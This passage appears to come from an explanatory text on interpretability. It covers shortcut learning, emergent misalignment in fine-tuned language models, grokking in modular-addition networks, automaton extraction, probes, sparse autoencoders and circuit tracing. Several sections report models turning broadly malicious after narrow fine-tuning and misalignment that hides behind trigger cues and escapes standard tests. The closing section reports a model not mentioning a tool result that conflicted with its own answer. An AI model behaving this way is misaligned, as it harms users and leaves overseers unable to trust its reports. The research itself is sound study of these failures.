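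This makes rival rules harder to find, because an experimenter is unlikely to think of a rule based on a pattern nobody can see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network uses such cues, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the network computes.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The same design has produced a stranger result in language models. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of deliberately insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The examples fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave harmfully". The two rules predict different answers to unrelated questions, and some of the model's answers followed the broad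 rule. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts failed to predict the result in a survey registered before it was public.

Researchers usually measure misalignment by asking the model a set of harmless questions many times. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

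The effect has replicated widely. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models from three families, the smallest with 0.5 billion weights, after training on new datasets of harmful advice. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, produced it by training models to unlearn refusals in a narrow area. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found it in six models from three developers, and they cite work in which even training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, produced it.

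Inductive bias is one explanation for why a model learns the broad rule when the narrow one fits the examples equally well. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the broad one is more stable and more efficient. A related research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other areas made models learn the narrow rule. These models gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally.

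Another explanation is that the model already contains something like a villainous character, learned from its original training text, and that fine-tuning makes it more active. Wang and colleagues found such features in the model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that such a pattern of activations has a causal effect in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. When they transplanted it into a model that shared only its original training with the source, 2.83% of its answers became misaligned.

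Li and colleagues dispute the idea of a general evil persona. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. Questions closer to the data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict the scores after it. By contrast, when Li and colleagues instructed models to act evil, they found no consistent link between distance and harmfulness. The same training content also produced on average 52.5% less misalignment when written as code than as advice.

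Li and colleagues also tested whether the same internal pattern causes misalignment across fine-tuned models. They took a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment pattern from its activations cut this to 1.30%, but removing the pattern found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

This is good evidence against a single pattern common to all such models, but it doesn't rule out a persona-like pattern that matters in some of them, as Drake and Eberstadt report. The −0.73 correlation may be overstated. Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and show the layer with the best correlation for each model, and both choices tend to make a correlation look stronger. In three of their four datasets, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a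 harmful answer. The correlation also held in the fourth, the insecure-code dataset, which didn't have this problem.

### Is it only a fault of the data?

One objection is that shortcuts come from flaws in the training data. If the examples include cases where the right rule and its rival give different answers, the system should learn the right one, and there is nothing left to explain.

Much of the evidence supports this. When pneumonia rates at the two hospitals were equal, there was no measurable gap between performance at home and in Indiana. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue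 the coin by continuing to train in the changed levels, without any information about rewards there.

Which examples are added matters more than how many. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding X-rays doesn't necessarily reduce shortcut learning, but adding more accurately annotated and less biased ones can. The clearest comparison comes from a study of emergent misalignment, *Correct, Don't Delete*, in which Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a model on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and as many harmless conversations. Some versions of the training data left out part of the bad advice, and others replaced the same answers with correct ones.

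| Share of the bad advice treated | Misaligned answers after deleting it | Misaligned answers after correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad examples barely helped, probably because the other half still fitted the broad rule and nothing contradicted it, as a corrected answer does. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to *new* medical questions gave 23.1%, about halfway between the results for deletion and correction. This suggests that a counterexample works best when it closely resembles the bad example, much like Winston's near misses, although the difference was not statistically clear when Epifano repeated the comparison with three more training runs.

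A misaligned model can also be repaired afterwards, but the effect of the repair is easy to misjudge. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to repair a misaligned model, and that further examples of bad advice did not make it misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. Epifano later compared short rounds of training on equal amounts of text, and still found that corrected medical answers left 12.5 percentage points less misalignment than general conversation did.

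Better counterexamples repair a great deal, but someone has to know which rival rule to write them against. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether an image came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards. They learned only afterwards, by looking through the images by hand, that the two used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its pictures with the colours inverted. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can help with this search, each detecting one kind of shortcut. These networks found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a popular COVID-19 dataset and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. But a sharpness detector would miss a left-right marker. DeGrave and colleagues tried a second dataset whose positive and negative images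 came from the same region of Spain, and their networks still did much worse on images from elsewhere.

The objection also ignores the learner's role. D'Amour's 50 networks had identical data, so the data alone can't explain why they differed. The model could learn either the narrow rule or the broad one from the same bad medical advice, depending on a penalty during training. The invisible cues in CIFAR-10 predict the right answer on ordinary photographs, so they aren't mistakes in the data. They count as a fault only because people want a classifier to rely on roughly what people can see.

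### What a passed test leaves open

A behavioural experiment can show that a system uses a rule other than the intended one. If swapping a marker on an otherwise unchanged X-ray changes the network's prediction, the marker affects the answer, though other features may too. Passing a test is much weaker evidence that the system follows the intended rule, because it counts only against the alternative rules that the test inputs could expose.

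The standard check for a medical system is to test it at a new hospital, but a network could pass by using a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and that this ability carries over from one hospital to another. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network could use sex as the shortcut.

Standard tests of language models have missed a rival rule. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning afterwards on helpful and honest answers, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour. All three could produce models that looked fine on the usual questions but showed the same broad misalignment when the prompt contained cues from the harmful training data,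 such as a reference to code. The models had learned something closer to "behave harmfully in contexts like the harmful training data", and the usual questions didn't include those cues. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* finds that this can happen even without any harmless data, provided the harmful examples all contain a trigger. Epifano's misalignment rates come from a standard set of questions, so they may not reveal this kind of misalignment.

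Even when a system fails a test, the rule it follows may remain partly unidentified. Langosco and colleagues ruled out "go to the wall" for the CoinRun agent, but they say other objectives might fit its behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of behaviour separately and finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ markedly in which behaviours changed.

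Testing every input would show which rule a system follows, and this is easy for the spam filter with eight possible messages. The X-ray networks, however, took pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10¹²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, so experimenters have to choose which to test based on the rival rules they have thought of. For some properties, a mathematical proof can cover a whole region of inputs at once. For others, the best option may be to use the network's internals to choose inputs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* finds that a prompt is more likely to bring back suppressed behaviour if it produces activations like those from training, and that similarity in wording predicts this less completely.

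## Small networks trained on a task whose rule is known

A network that reads X-rays has too many possible inputs to test them all, and nobody can write down the exact rule it should follow. Some researchers therefore study small networks trained on tasks with a known rule and few enough inputs to test every one. The most popular such task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number *p*. If *p* is 7, then 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) points out that the table of sums is finite, so researchers can test a network on every pair of numbers left out of its training.

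Even a complete test doesn't show how the network gets its answers, since a network that had stored the whole table would also pass. But people understand modular addition well enough to work out how a network could compute the answers instead, and how its activations should then change from one pair of numbers to the next. They can compare these predictions with the network's activations.

### Addition on a circle

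In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for *p* = 113. The network had an attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the input, followed by a layer of 512 units. They concluded from its weights and activations that it adds in three steps.

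First, the network maps each number $a$ to the point on a circle at angle $2\pi ka/p$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the point by the cosine and sine of this angle. With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the seven numbers are in order around the circle, a seventh of a turn apart, while with $k = 2$ consecutive numbers are two sevenths of a turn apart.

Second, it combines the two points into the point for their sum. Writing $w$ for $2\pi k/p$, the school identities for this are

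$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Third, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

For 5 + 4 with $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities turn these into −0.22 and 0.97, the position of 2 on the circle. The table shows the scores for this frequency, for $k = 2$, and for the two together.

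| Answer | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the wrong answers 1 and 3. Adding the second frequency increases the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high on one circle score low on the other. With $p = 113$, a single frequency would give a lead of about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

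The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million in all. A weighted sum of five cosines, with one fitted weight per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores. A formula can fit a network's outputs closely without describing how the network computes them, so Nanda and colleagues also used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a computation to see how the answers change.

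Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. Under the proposed explanation, the last layer should read only ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Deleting those ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas in sines and cosines didn't change accuracy. The other 79 units fitted the formulas less well, so the explanation is less complete for single units than for the network as a whole.

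### The late jump

This network got every training pair right early on but did badly on the held-out pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could see what was happening during the delay. At each stage of training, they calculated how well the network would do with only those frequencies and how much worse it would do on its training pairs without them.

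| Passes through the data | What the measurements showed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It came to rely on the frequencies, while held-out performance stayed poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded, and held-out performance jumped |

So the network learned the method gradually, though for thousands of passes neither the training score nor the held-out score reflected this. The held-out score jumped when the memorised answers stopped interfering.

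The likely cause is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Once the loss is near zero, further training does little except shrink the weights, and the circular method needs smaller weights than memorisation. These networks never generalised without weight decay or something similar, and the delay disappeared when there were enough training pairs.

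*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the frequencies emerge in a simpler two-layer network. Several frequencies compete within each unit, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the layers grows fastest. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequencies a network ends up with. A single unit gives a noisy signal, but the units for each frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel when the network adds their outputs. This result depends on having enough units. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a unit trained alone need not settle on a single frequency.

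Grokking also depends on the task and the network's design. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 networks trained on modular multiplication showed the delay, which for *p* = 97 was about 3.5 times as long as for addition. Networks trained on sparse parity, the task of determining whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s, generalised as soon as they fitted the training data. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that the delay on modular addition can disappear if people build an inductive bias into the network by matching its design to the symmetries of the task.

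### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues call the three-step method the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), they report that very similar networks can add in another way. They trained transformers with *p* = 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention so that every position counted equally. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which is hard for a network with fixed attention.

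Such a network takes the average of the two points instead. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network then only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, and ordinary units can do this by computing absolute values. The regions nearest to each line look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza. Its scores are

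$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and the second is the Clock's score. With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2, and the Clock scores the right answer at 1 for both. The Pizza scores it at 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

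The fixed-attention network had this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and its mistakes depended on the difference between the inputs. With three circles, which have different pairs of numbers opposite each other, it got 91.4% right. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in each circle's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. As Zhong and colleagues moved the attention gradually from fixed to normal, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock.

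Many networks did neither. Of the transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. Their criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have used imperfect circles rather than new methods.

Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one more general method. The table for 5 + 4 illustrates this method. Frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, and only 2 gets a positive score from both. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number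 from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the network uses overlapping groups of numbers instead.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to put the correct answer comfortably ahead grows only with the logarithm of *p*, and they found this growth in several types of network. But the simplest networks, with a single hidden layer and no learned positions for the input numbers, use every available frequency. Adding a layer or learned positions reduces the number to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

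In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They looked at the values entering the layer of units after attention. In both networks, these values formed the same flat disc for each frequency, as they would if each network had added the two points. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly identical results with fixed and normal attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

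This is good evidence about the first stage of the computation, but the two networks may still process the same disc differently. Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza's scores depended far more on the distance between the inputs than the other network's did. The parts of the original account that the ablations tested directly, the five frequencies and the final scores, have held up. The disagreement is over how the network gets from two points to their sum.

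A similar disagreement arose over networks that learn to combine permutations, such as rearrangements of five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of modular addition to these networks, and Stander and colleagues then described a different algorithm in them. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed. They tested all three explanations by using each to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Other researchers had already done this for a network that picks the largest of four numbers. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, but for only 45% of the networks. Neither of the earlier explanations gave a useful guarantee, though both had looked convincing.

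### Learning a machine by asking questions

Another approach is to extract a finite-state machine from a network by querying it systematically. A finite-state machine is a simple program that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns such a machine from a teacher who answers membership queries, about whether a given string belongs to the language, and equivalence queries, about whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposed machine is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which is a string that the machine misclassifies.

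Suppose the language consists of all strings of 0s and 1s without two 0s in a row. The learner first asks about the empty string, 0 and 1, and the teacher says that all three belong. The simplest machine that fits has one state and accepts everything, so the learner proposes it. The teacher replies with the counterexample 00. This shows that two strings can both belong but differ in what may follow them, so the learner starts to ask whether each string still belongs when a 0 is added to the end.

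| String so far | Does it belong? | Does it belong with a 0 added? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | Yes | No |
| 00 | No | No |

Each distinct row becomes a state. The strings 1 and 01 behave like the empty string, so they lead back to the first state, and every string that begins with 00 stays in the third. The learner proposes this three-state machine, and the teacher confirms it. In Gold's setting, a learner that received only strings in the language could not identify languages of this type. The problem becomes fairly easy when the learner can choose its questions and receive counterexamples.

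In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used a trained network as the teacher. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM spam filter, keep a list of numbers as their memory of the input so far. The researchers answered membership queries by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are much harder because there are infinitely many strings to compare.

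They solve this by building a second, rough machine from the inside of the network, grouping similar memories. They look for a string on which this machine and the one L* proposes disagree, then run the network on that string. If L*'s machine was wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rough machine was wrong, they split one of its groups and continue. Every counterexample found this way is real, but when the two machines agree, they may still both differ from the network.

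The method took under two seconds to recover the right machine from each of seven networks trained on standard test languages. In a harder experiment, it recovered the intended machine exactly from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated machines.

The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with perfect scores on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within about five seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while random testing found no errors in 400 seconds. Another network had classified about 44,600 strings of brackets and letters perfectly, but the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

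In the experiments on shortcuts, a person had to think of a rival rule before testing for it. L* generates rival rules itself, and each mismatch with the network leads to a better one. But it works well only if the network's behaviour matches a fairly small machine. For the email network, L* had reached a machine with 134 states when time ran out, which did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues had shown that the network was wrong but had not found what rule it followed.

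### Rules in words

Researchers have also tried since the 1990s to turn networks into sets of logical rules. In *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that the early methods were designed for small datasets and often produced rules that matched the network poorly. Their own method, NeuroLogic, starts with the units that contribute most to a given class. It sets a threshold for each unit, which turns the activation into a true-or-false condition, and then searches for combinations of conditions that predict the class. To interpret a condition in a large image classifier, it finds regions of the picture whose removal makes the condition false, and a person names those regions.

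One rule from ResNet, a widely used image classifier, is that a picture shows a dog if it contains a nose, legs and ears. Cats have all three too, so if the network can tell them apart, it must do so by which noses and ears push the activations over their thresholds. The English rule is easy to read but omits this. The version with thresholds is more exact, but a person can't read it without knowing what each unit responds to. So the rule doesn't yet answer Lillicrap and Kording's question of how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

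### Does training search for short programs?

Based on cases like modular addition, some researchers suggest that deep learning works because training is in effect a search for compact programs that explain the data. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can fully implement this learner, but training might be a workable approximation.

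Grokking is probably the clearest evidence for this. The network had already fitted the training pairs by memorising the answers to about 3,800 sums, yet further training replaced those answers with a method that takes a few lines to write down. Compression bounds from learning theory also support this, since they show that some trained networks contain much less information than their size allows.

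Researchers chose modular addition because it has a simple solution. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other operations in modular arithmetic are harder to analyse, because some have no known algorithm to look for. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) divides formulas in modular arithmetic into those that a simplified type of network can learn and those that it can't. Finding a compact program where one was sure to exist is little evidence that one can be found for photographs or everyday prose, where the best rule may include many arbitrary details.

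A network may contain a compact program even when researchers can't see it. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, explains the learned method as a clock with the numbers in a different order. For example, when *p* = 7, only remainders after division by 7 count, and every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 5 is the 5th power and 4 is the 4th. Adding these exponents gives 9, which is 3 on a clock with six positions, and the 3rd power of 3 is 27, which leaves 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 5 × 4 = 20 also leaves 6. The method turns multiplication into addition, but researchers wouldn't notice this without knowing how to order the numbers.

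This reply has some force, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because any network that looks untidy might have a tidy description that nobody has thought of. Tasks with a known, short rule are therefore a useful test, and their results are mixed. The shortest version of the circular method would use one frequency, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks rarely do this. Extra frequencies make the program only slightly longer, but they suggest that scoring the right answer well above the others matters more than brevity. The preference for the compact method also depended on weight decay or a similar setting, which penalises large weights rather than long programs. The rule for simple email addresses fits on one line, but a network trained on 40,000 examples scored perfectly on its test while following a different, far more complicated rule.

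## Methods for reading the inside of large networks

Nanda and colleagues could work out how a small network adds because they already knew the mathematics of adding on a circle. Researchers don't know what method to look for in most of what a large language model does. At every layer, the model computes an activation vector for each token, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. Methods for interpreting these vectors differ mainly in what a researcher must supply. Some require a concept that the researcher can name and illustrate. Others require only a large collection of text, from which they produce a list of features. Some methods from 2026 turn activations into words.

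In a transformer, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers alternate with blocks of units that researchers usually call neurons.

### Probes for a named concept

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes another network's activations as input. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents whether a message is in French. They run messages in French and other languages through the model and save one layer's activation vector $h$ for each message. Then they train a single unit, much like the earlier spam filter with two inputs, to compute $w \cdot h + b$ and give a positive result for French. The model's weights don't change. If the probe does well on new messages, the layer contains enough information to recognise French, in a form that one weighted sum can extract.

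A probe has to be simple for its success to reveal much about the model. A large network could work out the language of the text for itself from almost any record of the words. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* restricts probes further, to a few neurons or just one. It reports that the early layers of language models represent many features with combinations of neurons, while middle layers seem to have single neurons for some higher-level features of the context.

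Because a probe learns from examples, it can also learn a shortcut. If most of the French messages are about food, the probe may detect food instead of French. Even a probe that does detect French doesn't show that the model uses this information.

### Concept activation vectors

In 2018 Kim and colleagues introduced a method, known as TCAV, for testing whether a concept affects a network's answers. One of their examples asks whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras. "Striped" isn't one of the classifier's classes, so the researcher defines it with examples and counterexamples:

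1. Collect pictures of striped things, and random pictures as counterexamples.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the striped side.
4. For each of many zebra pictures, calculate whether a tiny step along $v$ would raise or lower the network's zebra score.
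5. Report the fraction of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

The fourth step uses a directional derivative. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for picture $x$, and $g$ is the rest of the network up to the zebra score, then

$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{g(f(x) + \varepsilon v) - g(f(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla g(f(x)) \cdot v$$

This is the same kind of slope that gradient descent uses, but it describes a change in the activations instead of the weights. Even a meaningless direction will raise the score for some pictures, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets of counterexamples. They discard any concept whose results are not clearly different from chance.

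A concept can be readable from a layer even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the layer has two neurons, with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the rest of the network computes the zebra score as $3h_1$. If $h_2$ is high for striped pictures and low for all others, the classifier finds $v = (0, 1)$ and separates the two sets perfectly. But the slope of the zebra score along $v$ is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, because the score doesn't depend on $h_2$. Unused information like this can remain in a real network because removing it often wouldn't reduce the training loss.

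The test can also give a false positive. Suppose most of the striped pictures show grass, and grass raises $h_1$. The classifier might then learn $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which gives a slope of 1.8, all of it due to the grass. Adding striped pictures without grass and grassy pictures without stripes would help, but more random counterexamples won't fix the problem.

The derivative describes the effect of only a tiny step, and a larger step can have a completely different effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) studied steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. He found a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also found two vectors that each steered towards their own task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one.

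Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors with these properties, so the result shows that such vectors exist but doesn't show that concept vectors usually behave this way. He replies that directions found by other methods are no more natural, though he accepts that some directions may behave simply. Researchers who steer with a concept vector therefore need to test it at the strength they intend to use.

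### More features than neurons

Probes and concept vectors can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. The obvious way to find others is to examine each neuron and note what activates it. Researchers did this with InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with each other a little. This interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time.

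Two neurons can represent three features in this way if the directions for features A, B and C are a third of a turn apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Reading a feature means multiplying the activation vector by the feature's direction, component by component, adding the products, and replacing a negative sum with zero.

| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for A, B and C |
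|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are correct when only one feature is present, too low when two are, and useless when all three are. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, B or C is present in only about 2% of the inputs that contain A. The second neuron has a positive activation for B and a negative one for C, so someone looking at that neuron alone would find two apparently unrelated meanings. A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions.

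*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The features might be perpendicular to each other but not line up with the neurons, and this doesn't require more features than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, another image classifier, and found that principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. Principal components are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and there are never more of them than neurons. The result therefore shows that AlexNet's neurons are a poor choice of units, but it doesn't show that the network uses superposition.

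### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to split activation vectors into features without any labels. It takes an activation vector $h$, turns it into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Training on activations from a large collection of text minimises the loss

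$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

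*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that features found with sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than directions from other methods, by automated measures. The features also helped explain how a model chooses between names when completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With them, researchers could identify what was responsible for the answer in finer detail than with earlier ways of dividing up the model.

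The loss rewards short lists, which need not consist of the features the network uses. In the example with three features, B and C together give the vector (−1, 0). Listing both at strength 1 adds $2\lambda$ to the loss, but a single "B and C" feature in that direction would add only $\lambda$. If the two often occur together, training may well add the combined feature. In a language model, this could produce a feature for French food whether or not the model represents French food as a single concept. Researchers also find that a larger autoencoder can split one feature into several narrower ones, and that the part of $h$ it fails to rebuild has no interpretation.

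A person or a language model still has to label each feature, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. This is learning from positive examples, and it has the same weakness as in Gold's setting, since none of these passages can show that a label is too broad. Finding that out requires passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

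### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, is a method for studying how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't show. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features involved and how much each contributed to the others and to the output.

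The method replaces each block of neurons with a transcoder. This is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the block will output, instead of copying its input. The researchers run a prompt through the original model, record how attention moved information between tokens, and hold that pattern fixed. They also add correction terms for the transcoders' errors so that the final output is unchanged. Each feature's input is then a simple sum,

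$$\text{input}_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s w_{st}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature or correction term and $w_{st}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$ on this prompt. The product $a_s w_{st}$ is the contribution that the graph displays as an arrow. A full graph is far too large to read, so researchers remove the small contributions and group similar features. Then they check the main steps by changing features in the original model.

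In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph to investigate an odd answer from Claude Opus 4.6. A user had asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

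In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" was active at the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the model relied more on its own earlier calculation than on the tool's output. The graph doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the conflict, or why attention favoured the earlier result, because the method treats the attention pattern as given.

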